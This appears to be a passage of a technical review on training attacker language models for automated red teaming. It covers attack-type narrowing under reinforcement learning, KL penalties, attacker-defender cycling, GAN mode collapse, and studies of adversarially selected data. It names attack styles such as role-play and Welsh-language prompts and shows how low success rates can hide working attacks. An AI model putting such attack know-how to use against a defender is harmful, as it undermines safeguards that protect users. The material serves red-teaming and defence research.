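An attacker can narrow quickly even when its best attack is only slightly better than the rest. Suppose it starts with five attack types in equal shares, one of which succeeds 30% of the time and the other four 20%. The log-odds of the better type (the logarithm of the ratio of its share to the combined share of the others) start at $\ln(0.2/0.8)\approx-1.39$ and reach $\ln 9\approx2.20$ when its share is 90%. If each update raises the log-odds by 0.1, the better type makes up half of all attempts after 14 updates and 90% after about 36.

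Over those 36 updates, the attack success rate rises only from 22% to 29%. Each of the other types drops from 20% of attempts to 2.5%, although its success rate per attempt is still two-thirds that of the favoured type.

The constant step is a simplification. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the actual rate for a policy that has one adjustable score per outcome and trains on expected reward in very small steps:

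$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\pi_i a_i-\pi_j a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the success rate of type $i$ minus the attacker's current average. In the five-type example, the log-odds then rise slowly at first, fastest when the better type has half the attempts, and slowly again near the end. With a learning rate that makes the first step 0.1, the better type reaches 90% after about 32 updates.

Because an attack's current share multiplies its advantage, an attack can also come to dominate just by being common. Suppose role-play and Welsh always succeed and make up 30% and 20% of attempts, while the other half of the attempts always fail. Both have an advantage of 0.5, but role-play gains on Welsh at a rate of $0.3\times0.5-0.2\times0.5=0.05$. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised model in which the successful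 type that starts out most common eventually takes all the probability.

Sinha and colleagues produced this effect on a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The learner found both early on, but even with a bonus for randomness, GRPO eventually trained it to go to the 35-path end point nearly every time. In red teaming, an attack type with many workable phrasings could similarly crowd out an equally effective type with few.

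An attack that has become rare is hard to recover. If its share of attempts is $\pi$, it appears at least once in a group of $G$ attempts with probability $1-(1-\pi)^G$, or about 1.6% when $\pi$ is 0.1% and $G$ is 16. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of its update also shrinks towards zero as $\pi$ does. Once the defender starts to change, an abandoned attack may therefore begin to work again while the attacker hardly ever tries it.

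Narrowing is easier to measure in problem solving than in the attack-writing language models of later experiments, because a program can check both whether an answer is right and which solution it is. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a set of five kinds of problem with many correct answers, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbours match. They measured diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. They trained a Qwen model of three billion parameters with three reinforcement-learning methods, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, a variant of GRPO, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

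Both groups also tested a remedy. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the group, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. In theory, each outcome's share of attempts then settles in proportion to its reward, so the better attack in the five-type example would end up with about 27% of attempts and each of the others with about 18%. On tasks where the model had to find every cause-and-effect diagram consistent with some data, it found 44% of them with this method, against 16% with ordinary GRPO.

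d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one example of each distinct solution and keep training on all of them equally. On average across the five kinds of problem, two correct answers differed 0.4% of the time after ordinary training and 37.6% of the time with this replay. The model also solved more problems within eight attempts (75% against 44%). Giving the ordinary method 50% more samples closed neither gap.

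Both remedies need a way to tell one solution from another. A program can do this for graph colourings, but in red teaming someone has to first decide what counts as a different attack.

### How much variety a KL penalty preserves

Developers can subtract a KL penalty from an attacker's reward, just as they do in RLHF. The best solution is then the one behind DPO, the reference model reweighted by reward:

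$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r(y)$ and substituting it into the penalised objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi^*$ is the best solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) therefore treats this kind of training as an attempt to match the distribution $\pi^*$.

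If two attacks are equally probable under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities under $\pi^*$ is $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that linear gaps in reward therefore become exponential gaps in probability. With five equally probable attack types and a gap of 0.1, the optimum depends heavily on $\beta$:

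| $\beta$ | Best type relative to each other type | Share of the best type | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 40% | 24% |
| 0.028 | 36 times | 90% | 29% |
| 0.005 | 485 million times | nearly 100% | 30% |

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under expected reward, which is true of their idealised model without a penalty. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and at $\beta=0.1$ all five attack types survive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse in an adversarial game, because every action that the reference model might take keeps a probability above zero. But that probability may be too small to matter. At $\beta=0.005$, each of the four weaker attacks has a probability of about two in a billion, so a run of a million attacks would almost certainly include none of them.

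The table assumes that chance decides each attempt, so every attack of the best type has an expected reward of 0.3. Suppose instead that some prompts always work and the rest never do, and that 30% of the best type's prompts work, compared with 20% for each of the other types. Every working prompt now has a reward of 1. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference model restricted to its successful outputs, in their original proportions. The best type would have a share of $0.06/0.22$, or 27%, and this is already true at $\beta=0.1$. Real defenders usually sample their replies, so the same prompt may work on one try and fail on the next, and attacker training probably lies between these two cases.

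Training may not find this more varied optimum even where it exists. Dymetman argues that a network can easily learn to repeat one successful output, but may be unable to represent all the successful outputs in the right proportions. When $\beta$ is small, the objective then favours whichever achievable policy succeeds most often, which is usually a narrow one. His toy model writes sequences of three symbols, nine of which are valid. Each symbol can depend only on the one before it, but a sequence is valid only if its first and last symbols match. At $\beta=0.1$, training put 97% of the probability on one sequence, although the same kind of model could have come much closer to the ideal mix. He presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

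GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum. This removes the reference model's bias, but it can't help with a kind of attack the attacker never samples.

### Why two learners can go round in circles

All of this assumed that the defender stays the same. If the defender trains too, it learns to resist any attack the attacker overuses, and other attacks become more rewarding. This counteracts narrowing, but it also means each model trains against an opponent that keeps changing.

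Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In a red-teaming version, the attacker uses either role-play or prompts in Welsh, the defender can guard against only one at a time, and an attack works if the defender isn't guarding against it. When the attacker uses role-play, the defender does best to guard against role-play. The attacker then does best to switch to Welsh, the defender to guard against Welsh, and the attacker to return to role-play, which starts the cycle again.

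An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. Here the only one is for both sides to split their choices evenly. Let the attacker use role-play with probability $\tfrac12+u$ and the defender guard against role-play with probability $\tfrac12+v$. The attack success rate is then $\tfrac12-2uv$. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, the attacker to raise this rate and the defender to lower it, the updates are

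$$u\leftarrow u-2\eta v, \qquad v\leftarrow v+2\eta u.$$

Squaring and adding shows that each round multiplies $u^2+v^2$ by $1+4\eta^2$, so the pair spirals away from the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.05$, one circle takes about 63 updates, and the distance from equilibrium doubles about every 139 updates until the probabilities hit 0 or 1. If the two sides take turns instead, they circle without spiralling outwards but still don't settle. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier proofs that alternating gradient steps at a fixed learning rate fail to converge in such games.

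During these cycles, the attack success rate rises and falls around 50%, so a low rate can be misleading. If the attacker uses role-play 90% of the time and the defender guards against it 90% of the time, only 18% of attacks succeed, but a user who wrote in Welsh would succeed 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues' theorem for self-play safety training describes the defender at an equilibrium, so it applies only if training reaches one.

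A small pull towards the middle can stop the cycling. If each update also shrinks $u$ and $v$ by a fraction $c$, the update multiplies $u^2+v^2$ by $(1-c)^2+4\eta^2$. At $\eta=0.05$, this factor is less than one when $c$ exceeds about 0.005, and the two sides converge. Near the equilibrium, a KL penalty has this effect if the reference models choose evenly between the options. If they don't, training can still settle, but at a different point.

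### Mode collapse in generative adversarial networks

Researchers worked on both narrowing and cycling in GANs years before they trained language models to attack each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a sample, such as an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a given sample is real. The generator trains to raise these estimates for its own samples. With $p$ as the distribution of real data, the objective is

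$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

If the data have distribution $p$ and the generator's output has distribution $p_G$, the best discriminator is $D^*(x)=p(x)/(p(x)+p_G(x))$. If the generator matches the data exactly, $D^*(x)=1/2$ for every sample.

A mode is a cluster of similar data, and mode collapse is a failure in which a generator produces only one or a few modes. The order of the minimum and maximum helps explain it. Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs. In the order above, the generator is fixed first and the discriminator is then optimised against it. If the generator made only cats, the best discriminator would give each cat a one-third probability of being real and each dog a probability of one. The objective would be about −0.95. An even mix gives −1.39, which is better for the generator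 because it minimises the objective.

In the reverse order, the discriminator commits first. If it rates cats even slightly higher than dogs, the generator's best reply is to make only cats, or even to repeat the one image with the highest rating.

In practice the networks take turns. The discriminator stays frozen during each generator step, as if it had committed first. Metz and colleagues describe each such step as "a partial collapse towards a delta function", meaning a distribution with all its mass at one point. The discriminator then learns to reject cats and the generator moves on to dogs, as in a game of matching pennies.

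Their remedy, unrolling, simulates several discriminator updates before each generator update and calculates the generator's loss against the result. The calculation accounts for how a change in the generator would alter those simulated updates. Making only cats now gives the generator a higher loss, because the simulated discriminator has already begun to reject them.

Metz and colleagues first tried unrolling on points drawn from eight small clusters arranged in a ring. Without unrolling, the generator moved around the ring and never gave much probability to more than one cluster at a time. With ten unrolling steps, it soon spread over all eight and stayed there. They showed these results in a series of pictures and gave no measurements.

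To count how many kinds of image a generator could produce, they built images from three randomly chosen handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, giving 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator and used a classifier to count the combinations that appeared at least once. The same number of real images would contain about 26 examples of each combination, so one that is missing from the generator's samples is very unlikely to be missing by chance. The table gives the average number of combinations that appeared, with standard errors.

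| Size of discriminator relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 ± 21 | 65 ± 35 | 236 ± 63 | 327 ± 75 |
| One half | 628 ± 141 | 524 ± 56 | 732 ± 45 | 817 ± 38 |

Ten steps of unrolling increased coverage about tenfold with the small discriminator, but doubling the discriminator's size without unrolling increased it twentyfold. Reasonably large networks produced all 1,000 combinations without unrolling, so Metz and colleagues had to shrink them to get mode collapse. Mode collapse therefore depends heavily on how well the discriminator can respond, and two-player training doesn't always cause it.

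The relative pace of the two networks also matters. On the ring, when the discriminator stayed close to its best reply, accounting for the generator's effect on that reply in the generator's update made no difference. When the generator took five steps for each discriminator step, accounting for this effect reduced the number of unrolling steps needed for stable training from ten to five. A fast attacker paired with a slow defender would be in a similar position.

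Looking at samples is a poor way to detect lost variety. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, images from GANs with and without unrolling looked about equally good. Metz and colleagues took training images and searched for the closest match each model could generate. Of the four versions they compared, the one with ten unrolling steps produced the best match for 61% of the images, while the one without unrolling did so for only 0.6%.

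Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, prove that simultaneous updates of an ordinary GAN converge if they start close enough to a suitable equilibrium. The main version of the theorem assumes that the generator can match the data exactly. A Wasserstein GAN, which uses the discriminator's raw score instead of a logarithm, can orbit an equilibrium forever. In an ordinary GAN, the logarithm curves the discriminator's objective, which pulls the discriminator back towards its optimum, much like the shrinkage $c$ in matching pennies.

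Nagarajan and Kolter also add a term to the generator's loss that penalises it when the discriminator's gradient is steep, and the discriminator therefore has a lot of room to improve. This makes both kinds of GAN locally stable. On the ring, a GAN trained with this penalty quickly spread its samples over all the clusters, while one with ten unrolling steps visited a few of them first. But the proof applies only near an equilibrium, and a new GAN usually starts far from one.

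### Discriminators that forget

The ordinary generator on the ring kept returning to clusters that the discriminator had already learned to reject. Two groups in 2018 independently traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. A discriminator normally trains on real data and the generator's current output, so it can forget how to recognise earlier fakes.

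Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the discriminator separately in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*. They trained a GAN on handwritten digits and collected 70,000 fakes at regular intervals. Then they trained a single new discriminator on the batches in order, until it converged on each, without showing it earlier batches again. Each time it moved to a new batch, its accuracy on the previous one fell steeply. This test is harsher than ordinary GAN training, in which the discriminator takes only a few steps before the generator changes.

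Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, observed the same thing during ordinary training. On the ring, the discriminator at update 3,500 classified fakes from update 3,000 as real. On digits, the discriminator's ratings of a fixed set of old fakes varied erratically over the rest of training.

They also reduced the problem to one dimension. The real data is the single point 0, and the generator outputs one number, for example 1. A discriminator trained on only these two points learns a slope that rates points further left as more real. The generator therefore moves left and overshoots 0, the slope reverses, and the generator comes back. When the discriminator was also trained on a single old fake from the other side of 0, it learned a peak at 0, and the generator stayed close to it.

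The obvious remedy is to store old fakes, but Thanh-Tung and Tran consider this inefficient for complex data, because the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. Liang and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for recognising earlier fakes. They ran each method ten times on the ring and gave the results a combined score for quality and diversity, on which real data gets about 7.9. The ordinary GAN averaged 2.8 and varied widely between runs. Elastic weight consolidation raised the average to 7.7 but slowed training by about 16%. A simpler penalty, which pulls all the discriminator's parameters equally towards their recent average, reached 7.3.

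That simpler penalty is a form of historical averaging. Metz and colleagues had reported no visible gain from historical averaging on the same ring, but the two groups used the term for different methods. Metz and colleagues trained the generator against an ensemble of past discriminators, and training became less stable the further back the ensemble reached. They suggest that a frozen discriminator is accurate only around the outputs it trained on, so the generator can exploit its mistakes elsewhere. In the version that helped, the generator faced a single discriminator that was still training but changed more slowly. For red teaming, this suggests that training the current defender to retain its defenses against old attacks may work better than training the attacker against old defenders.

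Thanh-Tung and Tran raised the average score on CIFAR-10 from 2.1 to 3.4 just by giving real images ten times as much weight as fakes in the discriminator's loss. Scores also varied far less between runs. A penalty that smooths the discriminator's ratings between real and fake images raised the average to 2.7. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, steadied the discriminator on the ring, but on handwritten digits the generator's images still kept changing from one digit to another.

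The results for text are less encouraging. Liang and colleagues added elastic weight consolidation to a GAN that generates image captions, to protect the discriminator's memory. The captions improved but became less varied. On a measure of shared phrases of up to four words, their overlap with human captions rose from 0.567 to 0.594, while their overlap with each other rose from 0.317 to 0.388.

### What carries over to language models

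A GAN generator is trained to match real data. If it stops making dogs, the discriminator is still trained on real dogs and learns to rate them highly, which rewards the generator for making them again. An attacker rewarded only for success has no set of real attacks to match, so it loses no reward by leaving out a type of attack unless that type would work better than the ones it uses. GANs can collapse despite the pressure to cover the data, so there is reason to expect attackers to narrow without it.

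An attacker can keep repeating its best attack against a frozen defender, but a defender that keeps learning can supply some of the missing pressure to vary attacks. At an equilibrium, all the attacks in use succeed equally often and no unused attack does better, because otherwise the attacker could gain by switching. This would be a useful safety guarantee, but it wouldn't rule out unused attacks that work equally well, and it would cover only attacks the attacker can write.

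Language attackers also get less informative feedback than GAN generators. The gradient a generator receives through the discriminator indicates how to make an image look more real, and on the ring the generator could slide from one cluster to the next. An attacker trained on success and failure learns only from the attacks it happens to write. Once it writes nothing but role-play, it can't move to attacks in Welsh by small steps. If the defender then learns to resist role-play, every attack in the group may fail, which leaves no learning signal. An attacker may therefore get stuck where a GAN would have cycled.

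An attacker has an advantage over a GAN generator because it usually starts as a pretrained language model that already knows many languages and styles, while a GAN generator typically starts from random parameters. A KL penalty can preserve some of this breadth, and varied seed requests keep the topics varied even if the tactics converge. But a model with broad knowledge may still give much the same answer every time. D'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for eight answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but there were only 1.16 different solutions per problem on average. They also found that different models settle on different solutions, so two models together cover more than either does alone. This is an argument for red teaming with attackers built on several base models.

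## Experiments with classifiers: data chosen by one model or written against it

Researchers can compare selected data with random data by training classifiers on each and counting their mistakes. They can also train a different kind of model on the selected data. If the data helps the model that selected it but not the other model, this is selector overfitting, and the difference in accuracy shows how large the effect is.

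These are the best-controlled experiments on selection loops, but they date from 2018 to 2023 and predate current language models. Their models label texts or copy answers out of passages. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters, and most were far smaller.

### Training a successor on another model's choices

In active learning, a model chooses which examples people should label next. Developers often keep the resulting dataset long after replacing that model. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested what happens when the replacement, which they call the successor, is trained on this dataset.

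Lowell and colleagues used four collections of 3,775 to 10,662 short texts. The tasks were to tell positive from negative reviews of films and of products, to tell subjective from objective statements, and to sort questions into six topics. They compared a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest gap, a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short runs of words, and a BiLSTM, which processes each sentence in both directions. Each model started with the same random 2.5% of the texts, then selected the ones it was most uncertain about for labelling. The researchers trained a new model of each type on the texts each selector had chosen, once with 10% of the pool labelled and again with 20%. They compared the results with training on the same number of random texts and averaged ten runs.

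When the selector and the successor were the same type of model, the selected data beat random data in 60.9% of comparisons. When they were different types, it did so in 37.5%. These figures also include two other selection rules, one favouring texts on which several models' predictions differ and the other favouring texts on which a single model's predictions vary under dropout.

Under the plain uncertainty rule, SVM and CNN successors each did better with transferred data than with random data in 9 of 16 transfers, but BiLSTM successors did so in only 2 of 16. Most of the differences were small. With 20% of the film reviews, for example, a BiLSTM scored 67.2% when trained on random data, 67.0% on data it chose itself and 65.1% on data chosen by an SVM.

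Data can transfer badly without having overfitted to its selector. With 20% of the product reviews, the data the BiLSTM selected lowered the CNN's accuracy from 74.1% to 71.5%, but it also lowered the BiLSTM's own accuracy from 68.0% to 66.3%, so it was simply a poor selection. The drop from 60.9% to 37.5% is better evidence of selector overfitting because it shows what changes when the successor differs from the selector.

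The results were better for finding names of people, places and organisations in text. On two datasets, Lowell and colleagues trained a neural network and an older statistical model, each on data the other had chosen, again by uncertainty. The other model's choices beat random data in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the eighth, with gains of up to 1.6 points. One plausible reason is that many sentences contain few names or none, so a sentence full of unusual names is useful to any model.

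It's hard to predict which of these cases a project will fall into. For 75% of the combinations of classifier, dataset and training-set size, at least one selection rule beat random data, but it wasn't always the same rule. Even switching pretrained word vectors changed the results noticeably. Developers could check their rule against a large random sample, but they would then have to pay for the labels that selection was supposed to make unnecessary.

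### Do deep and pretrained models avoid the problem?

Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019), in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million texts, mostly with a small, fast neural network called FastText.zip, to test how much the data it selected depended on chance factors such as the random examples it started with.

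The choices were quite stable. Runs with different starting examples shared 43% to 80% of their selected texts, depending on the dataset, compared with 1% to 4% expected by chance. For naive Bayes, a simpler method based on word counts, the overlap ranged from 14% to 90%. The network's choices also included 45% to 86% of an SVM's support vectors, the examples that determine its boundary, compared with 9% to 21% for random choices. Prabhu and colleagues concluded that the sampling biases known from traditional models "do not seem to translate to deep models" like theirs.

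They also tested a successor called ULMFiT, a much larger pretrained model. On four datasets, it trained on 10% or 20% of the texts and came within 2.4 percentage points of its published accuracy on the full data. On one dataset, it reached 99.2% accuracy with 10% of the texts, the same as with all of them.

This evidence conflicts with the results of Lowell and colleagues less than it seems to. High overlap between runs of the same model shows that its choices are repeatable, but they would also be repeatable if every run had the same bias. The SVM wasn't an independent check, because it used features that FastText.zip had learned. The ULMFiT experiment compared the selected data with the full dataset rather than with a random sample of the same size, so it doesn't show that selection helped. Prabhu and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to other deep models.

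*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test with three pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. One model chose 1,500 texts in batches of 50, and the same model or a different one then trained on them. The researchers compared the trained model's accuracy over the whole run with its accuracy when trained on random texts. They used four datasets and three selection rules, with 20 random starts for each combination. The table shows how many combinations had significantly better or worse results with selected data than with random data.

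| Comparison | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, whole run | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Different model, whole run | 40 | 15 | 17 |
| Same model, after the first 500 labels | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| Different model, after the first 500 labels | 56 | 11 | 5 |

Changing the model raised the share of harmful results from 6% to 24% over the whole run, but only from 3% to 7% after the first 500 labels. Selector overfitting therefore occurred in these models, but it mostly affected small datasets.

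The selection rule mattered more than the choice of models. Plain uncertainty accounted for 11 of the 17 harmful transfers, while BADGE, which also selects for variety within each batch, accounted for only 2. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that plain uncertainty picks clusters of similar texts from one part of the class boundary at a time, so two models may start with different parts but cover most of the boundary after enough labels. The researchers also measured how closely one model's sequence of choices matched the one the other would have made. Closer matches went with better transfer on all four datasets, although the correlations were modest (0.11 to 0.38 in absolute value).

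All three models are transformers with similar pretraining, so replacing one with another is a smaller change than replacing an SVM with a BiLSTM. The result is encouraging for developers who move between similar models, but it is weaker evidence about moving to a very different one.

In *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022) still treat the mismatch as an obstacle for transformers. Annotators can't wait long between batches, so a small model often has to select the data, even though developers want to deploy a larger one. Earlier work found that a small model trained to imitate a larger one can select data for that larger model without a loss in quality. For successors other than the imitated model, Tsvigun and colleagues propose an extra step. That larger model trains on the human labels and then labels the rest of the pool. The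 researchers discard the labels that look wrong and train the successor on the remainder and the human labels. The successor therefore also trains on texts that the selector skipped, which importance weights cannot provide, but it may inherit mistakes from the model that labelled them.

### What simulated labelling leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers took texts that already had labels, hid the labels, and revealed each one when the selector chose that text. Margatina and Aletras (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that such simulations could make selection look worse or better than it would be in practice.

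Creators of public datasets usually clean them and often drop texts on which annotators disagreed. The remaining texts may be so uniform that any sample works about as well as any other, which would hide the benefits of careful selection. If the cleaning was poor, a rule that selects texts the model is uncertain about will pick many garbled or mislabelled ones. A real annotation team could throw these away, but a simulation usually keeps them. Margatina and Aletras cite a study in which uncertainty-based selection did badly at first but beat random sampling once the researchers removed such outliers.

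Other shortcuts in simulations favour selection. Researchers often start with equal numbers of examples from each class, which they can do only because they already have the labels. Their data usually comes from a single period, so the selector isn't tested on changing topics or language. They also assume that every text takes the same time to label, although texts that are hard for a model are often hard for people too and take longer.

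The models in these simulations are often badly tuned because there are so many of them. Testing five selection rules on five datasets, with ten rounds and five random starts each, takes 1,250 training runs before any tuning. A practitioner runs the process only once and so can tune the model, and that tuning might change how the rules rank. Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations are more likely to understate the value of active learning than to overstate it.

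Their criticisms weaken any estimate of how much selection helps in general, but they weaken the finding on successors less. A uniform pool would shrink both the benefit of selection and the harm from changing models, so it's a poor explanation for the large drop Lowell and colleagues found when only the successor changed.

### Questions written to beat a model

Active learning can only choose from existing texts, but in adversarial data collection people write new ones. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised study of this approach with 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions.

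The writers saw the first hundred words of Wikipedia articles and wrote five questions about each, with answers that appeared in the passage. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third had no model to fool. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question their model got wrong.

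Kaushik and colleagues used this work to build three training sets of 11,330 questions each, with the same number of questions about each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of the same writers' questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third contained questions from the writers who had no model to beat. They built three similar sets of 14,556 questions around ELECTRA. They then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times and counted how often the models' answers exactly matched the reference answers.

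The next table gives average percentage scores for the three sets built around BERT. The adversarial tests are three older sets of questions that people wrote to beat a model. The out-of-domain tests are twelve question-answering datasets from varied sources.

| Training questions | BERT, adversarial | RoBERTa, adversarial | ELECTRA, adversarial | BERT, out of domain | RoBERTa, out of domain | ELECTRA, out of domain |
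|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 16.9 | 32.8 | 20.6 | 23.4 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| Any from the same writers | 19.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 | 30.2 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| No model to beat | 17.7 | 24.3 | 20.6 | 33.2 | 43.9 | 35.9 |

Training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa a lot on the adversarial tests, and the other two models a little or not at all. On the out-of-domain tests, all three models had their best average after training on ordinary questions. BERT scored significantly higher with ordinary questions than with adversarial ones on nine of the twelve datasets, and more than ten points higher on six. The main exception was DROP, whose creators had also asked people to write questions that beat a model. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on DROP after training on the questions that fooled BERT and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones.

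The middle row separates two causes. It differs from the bottom row only in that the writers had a model to beat, which lowered out-of-domain scores by 1.3 to 3.0 points. In the top row, the researchers also kept only the examples that fooled the model, which lowered scores by another 4.6 to 6.8 points. Most of the harm therefore came from filtering on the model's mistakes, and the filter did not raise the average adversarial scores either.

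One reason may be that the filter changed the mix of questions. In test sets of 1,130 questions, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 written to fool BERT and 50 that did fool it. BERT was probably good at dates, so questions about them earned writers few bonuses. Another likely reason is that a question with a wrong or ambiguous answer can also "fool" a model. The researchers had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded all the work of writers who made too many errors, but some bad questions probably remained, and the filter would have increased their share.

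Mixing in other data doesn't always solve the problem. The researchers also added each set to 23,100 existing questions. Adding the successful adversarial questions raised BERT's out-of-domain average from 20.2% to 29.3%, while adding ordinary ones raised it to 35.4%. For RoBERTa, the successful adversarial questions lowered the average from 46.6% to 42.2%. With the unfiltered adversarial questions, RoBERTa reached 47.0%, close to the 47.7% it reached with ordinary ones.

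### Twenty rounds against an improving model

Kaushik and colleagues collected data in a single round against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) instead ran a full loop of 20 rounds on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage.

To make many rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten paragraphs, from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Three groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 statements per round. The first group had no model to fool, the second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third tried to fool one that was retrained after each round on everything the group had written so far. Other workers checked the labels, which left 6,911 to 7,684 statements per group. For the final test, experts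 wrote about 980 new statements on the same paragraphs, intending them to be difficult but with no model to fool.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. By the end, the model trained on data collected against the updated model was 84.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer mistakes than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that model was about 79% accurate. The model trained on data collected against the fixed model scored in between.

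Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied and difficult examples is hard to learn from, but that a large one covers more of the task. The statements written against the updated model did contain about 10% more distinct word pairs than the ordinary ones, and they were longer. Their labels were also harder to guess without the passage. A classifier that saw only the statement guessed correctly 70% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary data.

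The data also gives some support to the idea that writing statements against a model that keeps learning counteracts narrowing. On a scale where higher numbers mean more repetition, ordinary statements scored 41.2, those written against the fixed model scored 41.9, and those written against the updated model scored 39.5. The differences are small, but they're in the expected direction.

To check for selector overfitting, the researchers trained ALBERT, a different and stronger model, on the same data. It started at 69.1% and reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data written against the fixed model and 85.8% with data written against the updated one. The order was the same as for RoBERTa, but the best data led to only about 16% fewer mistakes than ordinary data, compared with 26% for RoBERTa. Part of the advantage may have been specific to RoBERTa, although a stronger model may have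 had less to gain.

This study shows that the harm from adversarial data can be temporary. A team that stopped after four rounds would have concluded that ordinary data was better. Total size alone doesn't explain the different results, since the training sets in the earlier study were larger. But those sets had only about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 statements per paragraph and updated the model along the way. Wallace and colleagues also kept statements that failed to fool the model, as did the unfiltered set in the earlier study, which did relatively little harm.

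The finding about out-of-domain tests still holds, however, because Wallace and colleagues found gains only on the ten paragraphs used in training. On two outside tests, models from all three groups did about as well as each other and the model they started from, so twenty rounds of adversarial data made little difference there. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, though the researchers found a few of them better value than many ordinary ones.

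A project on hate speech, described in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to safety training. Over four rounds, trained analysts wrote posts to fool a classifier, and the researchers retrained it after each round. For about half of the later posts, the analysts also wrote a version with a small change that reversed the correct label, much like the harmless lookalikes that reduced over-refusal in jailbreak training. The classifier improved substantially on a separate set of diagnostic tests, reaching 94%. No comparison group wrote posts without a model to fool, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the adversarial setup.

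### Test sets that penalise the model used to build them

Developers also use adversarial selection to make tests harder. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined how this affects comparisons between models. They filtered test sets for four language tasks, using each of 18 models in turn.

The filter first uses a model, called the adversary, to turn each example into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, using random parts of the training data, and deletes the test examples that enough of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until there are few examples left to delete. The researchers then trained all 18 models separately and tested them on the remaining test examples.

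Stronger adversaries generally produced tests that were harder for all models. On one inference task with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After the strongest adversary filtered the test, no model scored above 45%.

The order of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. This was partly noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one several places. But there was also a systematic effect. When the researchers had used the same pretrained model as the adversary, nearly every model dropped several places, except the weakest, which were already at the bottom. None rose.

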